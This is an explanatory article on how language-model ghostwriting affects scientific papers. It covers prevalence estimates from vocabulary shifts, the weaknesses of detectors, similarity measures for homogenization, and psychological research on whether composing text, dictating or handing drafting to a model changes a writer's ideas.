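# How language-model ghostwriting changes the ideas researchers publish

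## What ghostwriting by a language model means in research, and how its effects are measured

A ghostwriter writes text that someone else publishes without crediting the writer. Ghostwriters have long written politicians' speeches and public figures' autobiographies, and ghostwriting became common enough in medical research that journal editors wrote authorship rules against it. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have also been able to use large language models as ghostwriters. These are programs that have learned from large amounts of text to continue, rewrite or produce prose on request. In language-model ghostwriting, a model produces text and a researcher publishes it as their own.

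Ghostwriting by a language model has an easily visible effect on style, but it is harder to establish whether it also changes what researchers claim. A paper's wording reflects decisions about which result to present first, how much confidence to express and how to explain the finding. A model that rewrites a sentence can change those decisions along with the grammar. Researchers also use the same small number of models, so a slight bias could appear in thousands of papers.

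### Degrees of ghostwriting

The amount of help a model gives varies widely. Suppose a biologist writes, "The drug reduce tumour growth in mice, maybe because of less inflammation." Grammar correction would only change "reduce" to "reduces". Polishing, which means asking a model to improve the wording of ideas the author has already written down, might produce "The drug reduced tumour growth in mice, possibly by dampening inflammation." The polished sentence reads better, but it also says that the drug acts on the inflammation, which the biologist had not quite said.

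When drafting from notes or speech, a biologist types "mice, smaller tumours, inflammation?" or talks into a phone for two minutes, and the model writes the paragraph. The model does the formulation, which means turning a plan into sentences. It usually also does some of the planning, which means deciding what to say and in what order, and it has to replace the question mark with "may", "probably" or no hedge. If the biologist only asks it to "write a discussion section for a paper on this drug", the model also supplies the explanation for the results.

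Surveys suggest that researchers use language models more often for editing than for drafting. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) collects ten such surveys. In one, of 816 researchers between November 2023 and April 2024, half had used a model to fix grammar or rephrase, and 21% had used one to draft paragraphs from ideas. In another, of 5,229 researchers, 28% had used a model to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft. These answers are old for such a fast-changing technology, and people may under-report uses they find embarrassing.

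People tend to sign text that a model wrote for them. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), 30 people each produced four postcards from New York and posted them on a website. They wrote one card themselves and used GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, for the other three. Of those three, they could change up to 30 words of one, chose one from three options, and accepted one unchanged. When asked whom each text should belong to, participants placed all the model's cards much closer to "AI" than the card they had written, and being able to edit 30 words made no significant difference. Yet when they filled in a blank, free-text author field, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI for each type of model-written card.

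Draxler and colleagues call this gap the AI ghostwriter effect. They found it again with 96 new participants, and it was wider when participants believed that a human ghostwriter had written the card. One participant in the first study defended leaving the AI out because it "is really just a tool to say what the writer wants to say". Signing a postcard is low-stakes, so the size of the effect may not carry over to research. Readers of research can learn even less about AI use from the byline, because publishers such as Nature discourage or prohibit naming a text generator as an author and ask for a note in the paper instead.

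### How common the practice is

Few authors write that note, so most estimates of prevalence rest on vocabulary. The best-known comes from Liang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, published in 2025, which covers 1,121,912 papers and preprints from January 2020 to September 2024. Their method treats a body of papers as a mixture. If P describes how often each word turns up in human sentences and Q how often it turns up in model-written ones, the observed frequencies should follow

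(1 − α)P + αQ,

where α is the share of sentences that a model has substantially modified. Suppose a word occurs in 1% of human sentences and 5% of model-written ones. If it now occurs in 2% of all sentences, α is (2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 25%. Liang and colleagues do this for the whole vocabulary at once and take the α that makes the observed text most probable.

To get Q from model text with realistic content, they had a model summarize human paragraphs from before ChatGPT as outlines, then expand each outline into a full paragraph. Their α therefore measures text that resembles drafting from notes. Grammar correction has little effect on the estimate, which rose by about one percentage point when they used a model only to proofread abstracts.

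| Field | Abstracts, Sept. 2024 | Introductions, Sept. 2024 | Reading just before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 22.5% | 19.6% | 2.4% |
| Electrical engineering and systems science | 18.0% | 18.4% | 2.9% |
| Nature portfolio journals | 8.9% | 9.4% | 3.4% |
| Mathematics | 7.7% | 4.1% | 2.5% |

The last column shows the method's false positives, since hardly anyone could have been using ChatGPT in November 2022. After subtracting them, the method's estimate for computer science abstracts is still about a fifth of sentences.

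Later figures are far higher. Holzwarth and colleagues studied 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers and found signs of model-assisted writing or editing in 89% of those from December 2025. They start from words that suddenly became popular after 2022. The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts that month, while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. That left 67% of abstracts expected to lack the word, but 17 percentage points of them contained it, so a model had helped write or edit at least 17/67, or 25%, of abstracts. This is only a lower bound, because many model-edited abstracts don't use the word. The researchers raise the bound by testing sets of such words, until nearly every paper contains at least one.

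The 89% and Liang and colleagues' 22.5% are compatible. They come from different fields, 15 months apart, and Holzwarth and colleagues count a paper if any part of it shows a trace of model use, whereas Liang and colleagues count sentences. The breakdown by section is more relevant to ideas. In passages of equal length, the December 2025 estimate was 68% for Discussion sections, where authors interpret their results, and 32% for Methods. For 2025 as a whole, the estimate was 37% for countries where most people speak English natively and 72% for other countries. This gap is consistent with heavy use for language help but does not rule out other uses.

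All such estimates depend on how often the telltale words would appear today if nobody used a model, which nobody can observe any more. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026), an analysis of 207,111 papers, estimates this by projecting the words' earlier frequencies forward under three different assumptions. Only 0.81% of the 2025 papers in its sample disclosed using a model.

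Other counts of disclosure are as low or lower. Liang and colleagues read 200 computer science preprints from February 2024 and found two that mentioned a model. According to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026), researchers at Peking University found 76 disclosures in more than 75,000 papers published since 2023. Telescoper (2026), an astrophysics journal editor, writes in *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* that, in the editor's experience, researchers who declare their use understate it.

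Mathematics has quickly become an exception to this pattern. Abrishami (2026), in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, reports that the share was only 4% in April 2026, and that by August 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. The mathematician De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, checked by hand all 152 new preprints in two areas of mathematics during one week of September. He found that 53 (34.9%) reported using AI for the mathematics itself, and eight (5.3%) only for language, typesetting or figures. Another six reported no AI use, and 85 had no statement about it. So mathematicians are mostly disclosing help with the content. Help with the prose may well go unmentioned, and De Bie considers a statement about language editing advisable but in many cases optional.

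Biology falls in between. Abrishami's *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* reports that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using a language model.

### Why detectors miss edited text

Detectors that judge one document at a time struggle to separate ghostwritten papers from the rest. They work by adding up small clues. Some measure how predictable each word is to a language model, assuming that model text is more predictable than human text. Others are classifiers trained on labelled examples of both. An author who rewords a stock phrase, cuts a sentence or adds a caveat removes some of the clues, and a 250-word abstract contains few to begin with. Text that a model only polished is also hard to detect, because a person wrote it first. Lowering a detector's threshold catches more ghostwriting but also leads to more false accusations.

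*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich et al., 2026) reviews research on detecting model-written text and notes that trained classifiers fail when the text is edited in simple ways and wrongly flag writers who use non-standard English. OpenAI withdrew its own detector because of low accuracy.

Counting words over a whole literature avoids much of this trouble. If a word climbs from 1% to 2% of sentences, the change is unmistakable in a sample of 100,000 sentences, though finding the word in one paper doesn't show that a model helped write it. An editing experiment suggests that traces of a model's writing remain even after careful revision. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) analysed 869 keystroke logs of people revising abstracts for 45 computer science papers, working from either the authors' version or a model's.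 Before editing, the model's abstracts had clearer sentences but weaker links between them. These differences remained after an average of 300 edits per session, but they were moderate differences between averages, and the two groups would overlap far too much for anyone to classify a single abstract by them.

Marker words also become a weaker signal over time. Authors learned which words suggested they had used a model, and some of the most notorious, such as "delve", became embarrassing to use. In the astronomy papers, the excess of marker words more than halved between 2023 and 2026. People have also begun to use words the models overuse in speech, as Kosch and colleagues note, so a marker word may come from an author who used no model.

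Even a perfect count of the researchers who used a model on their text would not show how much of the writing the model did. Bu and He, who searched more than a million full papers for AI content, acknowledged to The Scientist that their method had limited ability to distinguish polishing from outright generation. To find out how the ideas changed, researchers have to compare the texts themselves.

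### Measuring how alike texts are

The usual tool is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A separate program produces the embedding, and texts with similar meanings get embeddings that are close together, like neighbouring points on a map. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

Treat each list as an arrow from the origin. The semantic similarity of two texts is then usually the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

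cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator multiplies the arrows' lengths. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. Researchers score a group of texts by averaging the scores of every pair. This average, called mean pairwise similarity, is the standard measure of homogenization, in which texts or ideas from different people become more alike.

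Suppose three researchers write drafts with the embeddings A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0, 1). Each has length 1, so the cosine equals the numerator of the formula. The researchers then have the same model polish their drafts, and the embeddings become (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28) and (0.8, 0.6).

| Pair | Before polishing | After polishing |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| A and C | 0.00 | 0.80 |
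| B and C | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Mean | 0.47 | 0.90 |

Most of the rise comes from C, which started with nothing in common with A and ended up where B had started. None of the three authors would notice this from their own draft.

The table also doesn't show whether the drafts got better. Each may be clearer than before, and a reviewer who read them one at a time could fairly rate all three higher. Collective diversity, which is how much a group's texts differ from one another, is separate from the quality of each text, and the two can move in opposite directions. Kosch and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a model made individual short stories better but made the stories as a group more alike.

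It is also unclear whether a rise from 0.47 to 0.90 reflects closer meaning or closer wording, because embeddings respond mainly to meaning but can be affected by wording too. Liang and colleagues had the same problem when they measured how close each computer science abstract was to its nearest neighbour. Abstracts with close neighbours showed more model use, but the similarity could have been in the writing or in the content.

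One partial remedy is to measure wording separately with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares how often two texts use each word, ignoring meaning. For example, suppose a draft consists only of "shows" and "growth", half each, and the polished version consists only of "growth" and "demonstrates", also half each. Over the words "shows", "growth" and "demonstrates", the distributions are P = (½, ½, 0) and Q = (0, ½, ½), and their average is M = (¼, ½, ¼). Each text's divergence from M is the sum, over the words it contains, of share × log₂(share ÷ share in M), which is 0.5 for both texts. The distance is the square root of the mean of those two values, about 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, a large change in wording even though the idea is the same.

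It is more worrying for science when a model changes a paper's claims but barely changes its wording. If a model turns "the drug may reduce tumour growth" into "the drug reduces tumour growth" in a 5,000-word paper, the claim becomes stronger, but the word distribution and the embedding of the whole paper barely change. To detect the change, researchers have to compare the two versions claim by claim.

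## How composing a text changes the writer's ideas

Comparing a draft with its polished version shows only changes to ideas the author had already written down. A ghostwriting model can also keep an author from having ideas that writing the text might have given them. People often express this worry as "writing is thinking". Since about 1980, psychologists and writing researchers have tried to identify when in composing new ideas arise. A model takes over some steps of composing and leaves others to the author, so the loss depends on which steps produce new ideas.

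### Composing as problem-solving

In *the process of writing*, Thomson (2026) traces the title phrase partly to Linda Flower and John Hayes, whose 1981 theory divides writing into three processes. Planning covers finding ideas, organizing them and setting goals for the text. Translating, also called formulation, turns the ideas into sentences. Reviewing means reading and changing the text. A writer can start planning again in the middle of a sentence, or revise a sentence before typing it, so the three processes are not successive stages.

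In *Modeling and Remodeling Writing* (2012), Hayes stopped treating planning and reviewing as separate processes. In his revised theory, even making a plan involves proposing ideas, putting them into words, writing them down and judging them. An author who types careful notes for a language model has therefore already done some composing.

In Flower and Hayes's theory, writers get new ideas by trying to have a particular effect on a reader. Someone who wants to persuade a sceptic has to answer the sceptic's objection, and may change their own mind in the process. Experienced writers compare alternatives for everything from the overall framing to individual words. An author who has a model put their ideas into words no longer makes most of the smaller comparisons.

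But the theory also gives a reason to favour ghostwriting. Planning, forming sentences and reviewing compete for the writer's limited attention, which is why people tend to write better if they outline first. If a model forms the sentences, the author has more attention left for planning. The theory therefore predicts that authors lose little if they still plan and review, and much more if they do neither.

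In 1987 Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia built on this framework to explain why some writers learn from writing and others don't. Novices mostly do what Bereiter and Scardamalia called knowledge telling, in which the writer recalls an idea, writes it down and recalls the next one. In knowledge transforming, the writer works out what to believe while working out how to explain it to the reader, and progress on one keeps changing the other.

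Suppose the biologist with the tumour drug wants to argue that it works by reducing inflammation. Readers will want to know whether inflammation fell before the tumours shrank. The biologist checks and finds that the lab measured it only afterwards, and so has to change both the sentence and their own view of the result.

If the biologist instead gives a model the notes "smaller tumours, less inflammation", it may return a fluent paragraph in which the drug reduces the inflammation and the tumours shrink as a result. The paragraph reads as if someone had already dealt with the problem, so the biologist has less reason to go back to the lab book. On Bereiter and Scardamalia's theory, authors who would have transformed their knowledge by writing lose the most when they use a ghostwriter, while those who would only have told what they knew lose almost nothing.

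### Ideas that arise while forming a sentence

Both of these theories assume that a writer retrieves an idea from memory and then puts it into words. Galbraith and Baaijen (2018), in *The Work of Writing*, argue that much of what people know is not stored in memory as ready-made ideas. They take this view of memory from artificial neural networks. A network trained on facts about plants and animals contains no entry for "canaries can sing". Given "canary" and "can", it produces "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing" from the strengths of its connections, and it uses the same connections for every other plant and animal.

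In their account, a writer's understanding of a topic works in the same way. The topic activates the network, the network settles on a partial answer, and the writer puts that answer into a short burst of words. Those words feed back into the network and make the ideas just expressed less active, so the next burst expresses something else, often a qualification or an objection.

Galbraith and Baaijen illustrate how writing can produce new ideas with an invented student who has to explain why a balance beam tips. The student writes that more weight on one side tips the beam, then adds that this holds if the weights are in the same place. The student then thinks that a weight near the centre might not tip it, and finally guesses that both weight and distance matter. The student did not start with this rule, but reached it because each sentence prompted the next.

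Galbraith and Baaijen call this process knowledge constituting. They combine it with knowledge transforming, in which the writer takes ideas already stored as separate memories and rearranges them for the reader. Rearranging makes the writer's understanding more coherent but adds no new content. Good writing needs both processes, but they interfere with each other because following a thought as it unfolds tends to produce a badly organized text.

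One research participant had to discuss whether dependence on the internet was a good development. She listed positive and negative effects, then tried to write a conclusion but didn't have one. Over several paragraphs she asked whether to ban the internet, decided against it, and remembered an alcohol industry slogan about enjoying drink in moderation. She ended up with "enjoy the internet but in moderation". She made that phrase the title, deleted the paragraphs that had led her to it, and wrote a short new ending.

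A model could have written a competent conclusion from her two lists, but then she might never have reached her own. The dual-process account predicts this loss when a model drafts from notes. Notes contain ideas the author can already retrieve, and the author would have found others while drafting. Authors should lose much less when a model only polishes their text, since they have already formed the sentences.

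### Experiments on discovery through writing

Galbraith's early experiments, part of the research behind the theory, compared making notes with writing full text. He used a questionnaire to divide people by self-monitoring, the degree to which they adjust their behaviour to their audience. In 1992 he found that low self-monitors had many new ideas after writing full text and few after making notes. The more new ideas they had after writing full text, the more they felt their understanding had grown. High self-monitors had more new ideas when they made notes, so forming sentences was not the best source of ideas for everyone.

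Baaijen and Galbraith (2018), in *Discovery Through Writing*, examined the writing process. They recruited 84 students at the University of Groningen and analysed data from 78. Each student spent ten minutes listing ideas about our growing dependence on computers and the internet, five minutes planning, and 30 minutes writing an article for the university newspaper. The researchers randomly assigned students to plan by writing either a structured outline or a single sentence giving their overall opinion. Before and after writing, the students rated how much they knew about the topic from 1 to 7.

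The researchers logged every keystroke to measure how much each student reorganized the text, for example by jumping back to insert a passage, and how spontaneously the student formed sentences. Spontaneous writers paused only briefly before a sentence and corrected it as they typed, while controlled writers paused for longer and made fewer corrections.

Students who reorganized more reported larger gains in understanding, although the correlation was weak (0.24). Spontaneous sentences were associated with larger gains among students who had written only a one-sentence opinion as a plan, but with a decline in understanding among students with an outline, whose gains were generally small.

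This pattern fits the dual-process account, in which an outline settles the ideas before writing sentences can produce new ones. It fits poorly with the problem-solving theories, which attribute discovery to careful, controlled sentences. Those theories also imply that writers who produce better texts learn more, but the experiment showed no such general relationship. Writers who planned loosely and wrote their sentences spontaneously gained the most understanding, yet they tended to produce worse articles. The quality of a paper is therefore poor evidence of how much its author learned by writing it, whether or not a model helped.

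The experiment also suggests that researchers lose more from ghostwriting when they give the model a vague opinion than when they give it a detailed outline. Turning a detailed outline into text added little to the students' understanding, whereas the largest gains came with developing a vague opinion in writing.

These results warrant caution. Baaijen and Galbraith randomly assigned the type of plan, but the students chose how to form their sentences. Perhaps students who were already working something out typed more spontaneously, and the typing contributed nothing. The study also measured understanding with a single self-rating, and people can mistakenly feel that they understand something better. In earlier studies, such ratings correlated at about 0.7 with the number of new ideas, but only under specific conditions.

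Most of the evidence also comes from Galbraith and his colleagues. They acknowledge that a problem-solving theory might explain the results after the fact, if forming each sentence counts as small-scale problem-solving.

A study by Perry Klein (2004), which Galbraith and Baaijen review, gives some independent evidence that composing a text changes the writer's ideas. Klein asked university students to think aloud while writing explanations of elementary science phenomena. Among the students whose explanations improved, a substantial minority wrote down a first explanation and immediately rejected it, without reasoning aloud in between. Seeing their own claim in words seems to have been enough to make them reject it. It is unclear whether they would have rejected the same claim as readily if a model had written it in a fluent paragraph.

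### Whether writing improves knowledge

Researchers have examined a related claim, that writing about a subject helps pupils learn it, and measured learning with tests instead of self-ratings. Bangert-Drowns, Hurley and Wilkinson (2004), in *The Effects of School-Based Writing-to-Learn Interventions on Academic Achievement*, combined results from 48 school programmes and found a small positive effect on average. Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay (2020), in *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics*, combined 56 experiments and found an average effect of 0.30 standard deviations, which would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 62nd percentile.

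Writing helps modestly, but these pupils were learning material their teachers already understood. A researcher writing a discussion section hopes to understand something that may not be in any textbook, and we can't infer from the school results whether writing helps more or less with that.

Results also vary a lot around the averages. Klein (1999), in *Learning Science Through Writing*, had 85 trainee teachers watch a science experiment, write an explanation, write a journal-style note and then explain the experiment again. Most gave a second explanation that was no more complex than the first. The share whose explanations became more complex was 43% among those who watched an experiment about buoyancy, but only 14% among those who watched one about the forces on a stationary object.

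An experiment by Arnold and colleagues (2017), also in Galbraith and Baaijen's review, helps explain who benefits. A hundred undergraduates studied texts on astronomy and took a test two days later. Some had written an essay from memory, some had written down everything they could recall, and others had only highlighted the texts or made notes on them. The students who wrote from memory understood the texts better, provided they were good at building an organized picture of what they read. Among those who wrote down what they recalled, the benefit appeared only if they wrote connected, well-organized sentences rather than a list of facts.

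This is evidence against the idea that jotting down points for a model is as good as writing. But the students themselves determined how connected their recall was, and those who already understood the text may have found it easier to write connected prose.

### Your Brain on ChatGPT

None of these experiments involved a language model. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known experiment that did in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They asked students from universities around Boston to write essays in 20 minutes on questions such as whether we should always think before we speak. One group used ChatGPT, another used Google search without AI answers, and a third used no tools. Each group had 18 people, who wrote three essays over three sessions under the same conditions.

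The participants wore electroencephalography (EEG) caps, which record voltage changes from brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. The researchers measured connectivity, or how strongly the signals at different electrodes depended on one another. Connectivity was strongest and most widespread in the group without tools, intermediate in the search group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them minutes after writing.

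In a fourth session, 18 of the participants switched conditions and wrote again on a topic they had already written about. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote without tools, and those who had written without tools now used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users showed lower brain connectivity in the alpha and beta frequency bands, which the researchers interpreted as under-engagement. The first-time ChatGPT users showed better recall and more activity in several brain regions. Kosmyna and colleagues concluded that relying on a model may build up a "cognitive debt", an impairment in thinking that remains after people stop using the tool.

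The brain recordings only weakly support that conclusion. Kosmyna told Scientific American that more connectivity can mean deep engagement with a task, but it can also mean inefficient thinking or overload (*Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, 2025).

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in their comment on the study, add that counting significant connections shows only which group had the stronger ones, not how active a brain was overall. By such a count, the ChatGPT group had more engagement in the beta band than the group without tools. They also object that the researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests without clearly explaining how they corrected for so many.

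The study was also small. Stanković and colleagues calculate that a design like this needs about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, almost three times as many as it had. The problem is worst in the fourth session, which had only 18 people in two groups. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that rewriting an essay on a familiar topic may use the brain differently from writing about a new one. No group repeated a topic with its usual tool, so the study can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of switching tools.

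The direction of one memory result is uncertain. According to Stanković and colleagues, the paper's results section reports that former ChatGPT users quoted their fourth essay more accurately than people who had just started using ChatGPT, but its discussion section reports the opposite. Evangelista (2026), in *Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?*, argues that the study has both conceptual and technical weaknesses.

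The quoting result from the earlier sessions is stronger but has a mundane explanation. People remember sentences they wrote better than sentences a program wrote for them. Stanković and colleagues note that quoting one sentence is weak evidence that someone understood the argument. The researchers also asked participants about their arguments, which would have been a better test, but did not report the answers.

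Search users quoted their essays about as well as people without tools. They had outside help with information but still formed their own sentences. Only the ChatGPT users, who could leave the sentences to a model, did worse, as one would expect if forming sentences matters for memory. But the *Your Brain on ChatGPT* website lists as a limitation that the study did not separate generating ideas from writing, so the ChatGPT users may have done less of both.

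Stanković and colleagues collected no new data, so their criticisms don't show that the effects are absent. A convincing replication would need a larger sample and a test of understanding. It should also give participants more time, because those in the original study complained of time pressure, which may have led them to copy. Even if the effects were replicated, they might not apply to researchers, who usually know their subject far better than these students knew their essay topics and who work on a paper for months.

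### Sentences, planning or time

If composing improves ideas, it may do so partly by keeping people on a topic for longer. Time alone does not explain Baaijen and Galbraith's results, because all their students had the same time for each task. Bangert-Drowns and colleagues found smaller effects in programmes with longer writing assignments. But few experiments compare writing with an equal period of other serious thought. In *Writing to discover*, van Meerten (2024) studied writing and rereading among undergraduates and concluded that combining them may work best. A researcher who saves a day by using a model could spend it rereading the data, and might learn more that way.

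There is better evidence that planning matters. In a 1990 experiment by Ronald Kellogg, jotting down ideas in no particular order did not improve the quality of students' texts, but making an ordered list did, and making a hierarchical outline improved it most. Better texts don't necessarily show better understanding, but Klein, Haug and Arcon (2017) measured both in pupils aged about 10 to 13, who had to argue how to classify a mammal. Pupils prompted to give reasons, propose an alternative claim and argue against it wrote better texts and got better at classifying animals. Pupils given only hints about relevant features of the animal also got better at classifying, but their texts did not improve.

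People seem to gain understanding from at least two of the several activities involved in writing: organizing an argument for a reader and forming sentences without a fixed plan. The claim that "writing is thinking" is therefore too simple. Someone who already has a detailed outline may gain little from writing it out, and some people think better in notes, as Galbraith's high self-monitors did.

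Discussing a paper with a model could preserve much of the benefit. A chatbot can easily produce the prompts that Klein, Haug and Arcon gave their pupils, and the author has to form sentences to answer them. On the dual-process account, this should work well if the author replies in connected sentences that develop a thought, and badly if the author types "yes, make it shorter". Speaking the answers may work as well as typing them, which experiments on dictation could test. Guido Makransky, an educational psychologist at the University of Copenhagen, told Scientific American that chatbots teach best when they guide students to ask reflective questions instead of giving them answers.

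Revising a model's draft is a less promising substitute. In Baaijen and Galbraith's experiment, reorganizing a text was associated with greater understanding, but the students were reorganizing their own sentences. The results for students who made outlines are a closer parallel, because a model's draft also has a structure before the author starts revising. These students could write good articles by keeping to their plan, without learning much. When they did learn something, their articles tended to be worse. Baaijen and Galbraith suggest that students with outlines revised mostly to make the text match the plan, whereas students without outlines were still working out the structure.

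An author who corrects a model's draft sentence by sentence is probably doing the same kind of repair. The draft may also shift the author's opinions towards those it expresses. The author would get the benefit of reorganizing only by being willing to take the draft apart. Da Silva and colleagues logged hundreds of edits per session, which shows that people work hard on such drafts, but an edit count doesn't distinguish rethinking an argument from tidying its wording.

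Baaijen and Galbraith propose a way of writing that would avoid the conflict between learning and quality. The writer starts with an overall goal but no outline, and writes a fast first draft without worrying about the reader. The writer then looks for the structure in that draft before revising it into an effective text. A model could do much of the revision with little loss to the author's understanding. If the model also finds the structure, the author doesn't do the reorganizing that was associated with greater understanding in the Groningen experiment.

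## What experiments comparing dictation with writing show

When people write, they form sentences and put them on the page at the same time, so it is hard to tell which activity helps them think. Dictation separates the two, because someone who dictates a letter to a typist chooses every word but never touches a pen or keyboard. If people compose as well by dictating as by writing, the physical act of writing probably contributes little to their thinking. Most of the experiments date from the 1970s to the 1990s, when many offices still employed typists.

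### Gould's experiments at IBM

In the 1970s John Gould, a psychologist at IBM, tested the common belief that dictation takes a long time to learn but is much faster than writing once learned. He gave adults a few hours of practice at dictation and had them compose one-page letters of varying complexity, some by hand and some by dictation. After that practice they dictated as fast as they wrote, and outside raters judged the two kinds of letter equally good.

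In *How Authors Think about Their Writing, Dictating, and Speaking* (Gould and Boies, 1978), people newly trained in dictation rated each of their letters right after composing it, after proofreading the typist's copy, and again two weeks later. At first they preferred their handwritten letters. Later they rated the dictated and handwritten letters as equivalent, as did people who rated them as recipients. An author's opinion of a text just after producing it is therefore weak evidence of its quality, which matters when interpreting how satisfied users of newer tools say they are.

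Gould gave the same tasks to eight male executives who had dictated regularly for years. They dictated routine letters only about 20% faster than the novices did, and complex letters no faster. They dictated 20–65% faster than they wrote, although the top speeds of speech and handwriting would have allowed a gain of 500%.

Gould's explanation was that planning took about two-thirds of composition time by either method. Suppose an executive needs 12 minutes to compose a letter by hand, eight to plan it and four to write it down. With a machine that put words on paper instantly, the letter would still take eight minutes, so the executive would be only 50% faster.

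But the top of the executives' range was above 50%, which suggests that they sometimes planned for less time when they dictated. Gould also found less planning time in experiments he published in 1982, in which 12 people wrote some letters and spoke others as recordings for the recipient to hear. Speaking took 35–75% of the time that writing did, but planning made up about two-thirds of the time in both. So if a spoken letter took six minutes instead of 12, the speaker planned for about four minutes instead of eight.

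Raters found the spoken and written letters about equally effective, so the shorter planning did not visibly make the letters worse. Perhaps handwriting is so slow that it gives people more time to plan than a letter needs. A researcher who doesn't yet know what a result means might need that time. Gould's speakers did not use the time they saved to plan more, although in theory producing text faster leaves the author more attention for planning.

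In another series of experiments, 24 participants composed about 45 different letters using several methods, and good authors did well with all of them. Gould concluded that composing is the fundamental skill and that the method is secondary.

People speak at 125–175 words per minute only when they already know what to say, which comparisons of speaking and typing speeds often overlook. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), a paper on AI and knowledge work, compares that rate with 19–40 words per minute for composing at a keyboard. In *Experiments with a Full Speed Speech-Driven Word Processor*, Murray, Arnott and colleagues (1990) gave students a system that could take in up to 200 words per minute, but the students averaged 27 or less when they composed summaries aloud.

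Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, and composing by voice can now be faster than typing. People still find the two about equally demanding, except physically.

### Seeing the text while speaking

Authors who dictate into a recorder, unlike those who write, can't see what they have said. They have to remember it or play back the tape, as Leijten and Van Waes (2003) note in *The writing processes and learning strategies of initial users of speech recognition*. The paper describes traditional dictation as a linear process in which speakers produce one sentence after another, revise little, and do most of that revision in their heads before speaking. Not seeing the text could affect authors' ideas. The students in Klein's think-aloud study who rejected their own explanations had just written them down and could see them.

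Gould and two colleagues removed this drawback with a simulated "listening typewriter". Participants spoke to what looked like a computer that could take dictation, while a hidden typist keyed in their words. The researchers concluded that people could probably compose letters with such a machine at least as efficiently as with traditional methods.

Murray and colleagues got less favourable results when they partially repeated this work with a faster transcription system. In one experiment, 22 students produced 10.9 words of finished text per minute by voice and 17.9 by hand, and half of them said that speaking took a lot more concentration. In another, 11 people composed more slowly with the speech-driven word processor than with a keyboard or a dictating machine. Most of them dictated first and edited afterwards, spending about five minutes dictating and 17 minutes editing. Because they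 had to give every editing command by voice, much of the delay came from editing and is weak evidence about composing aloud.

Murray and colleagues also varied when the words appeared on the screen. Ten participants composed at similar speeds whether the text appeared immediately, at the end of a sentence or only on request. Most found immediate text distracting when they were sure of what they wanted to say, but when it was delayed they could lose track of what they were saying in the middle of a sentence.

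The best evidence that visible text helps comes from children. In an experiment described by Leijten and Van Waes, Reece and Cumming (1996) had 30 children aged 10 to 12 compose texts by hand, by ordinary dictation and with a "Listening Word Processor", which also relied on a hidden typist. The texts composed with the Listening Word Processor were generally the best. The children's long pauses suggested that it also encouraged planning, which ordinary dictation did not. Reece and Cumming's explanation is that children who could see their text didn't have to remember it and could think about what to say next.

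That explanation depends on children using long pauses to plan, but they may pause for other reasons. Leijten and Van Waes also doubt that the result applies to professional adults. Writing by hand probably takes more effort for a ten-year-old than for a researcher, so children have more to gain from a typist.

Modern dictation software shows the text almost immediately, so researchers can revise as they dictate, but they also have to catch the software's mistakes. Leijten, De Maeyer and Van Waes (2011), in *Coordinating sentence composition with error correction*, give the example of "various" becoming "vary us". Both are real words, so a spelling checker won't flag them. Leijten and her colleagues planted errors in sentences that 60 students had to read and complete, and the students corrected large errors more accurately than small ones. In a paper, a small error such as "now" for "not"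 could reverse a claim.

### Dictation among academics

*Speaking versus typing* (Hartley, Sotto and Pennebaker, 2003) is a small study from outside the laboratory. It compared 14 letters that one academic, Sotto, had typed to another, Hartley, with 14 that he dictated after switching to speech-recognition software. Sotto's experience of writing changed a great deal, but his letters changed only marginally. The dictated letters had shorter sentences, fewer sentences of more than 50 words, and more uses of the first person. They did not differ significantly from the typed ones in length, readability, number of paragraphs or number of errors.

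These letters come from one experienced writer, and the measures concern style, so they can't show whether Sotto argued differently or thought of different things to say. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* predicts that typed texts will be shorter than spoken ones but have denser logical connections. Sotto's letters don't support the prediction about length, and nobody measured the logical connections.

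In *Writing Method And Productivity Of Science And Engineering Faculty* (1986), Ronald Kellogg surveyed 121 science and engineering faculty members about how they wrote journal articles and other technical documents. Those who used a dictation machine tended to report higher productivity, as did those who prepared detailed written outlines, worked somewhere quiet, or exercised vigorously before or during a writing session. Using a pen or pencil was one of the most common habits, but it had no relationship with productivity.

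These findings do not show that dictation made the academics productive. A professor with many papers to write has more reason to learn to dictate. In 1986, a senior professor was also more likely to have a secretary to type up the tapes and a large laboratory producing results to write about. The academics reported their own productivity, and few of them dictated, so a handful of unusually prolific people could account for much of the relationship. The number of documents they produced also does not show whether dictation led to better ideas.

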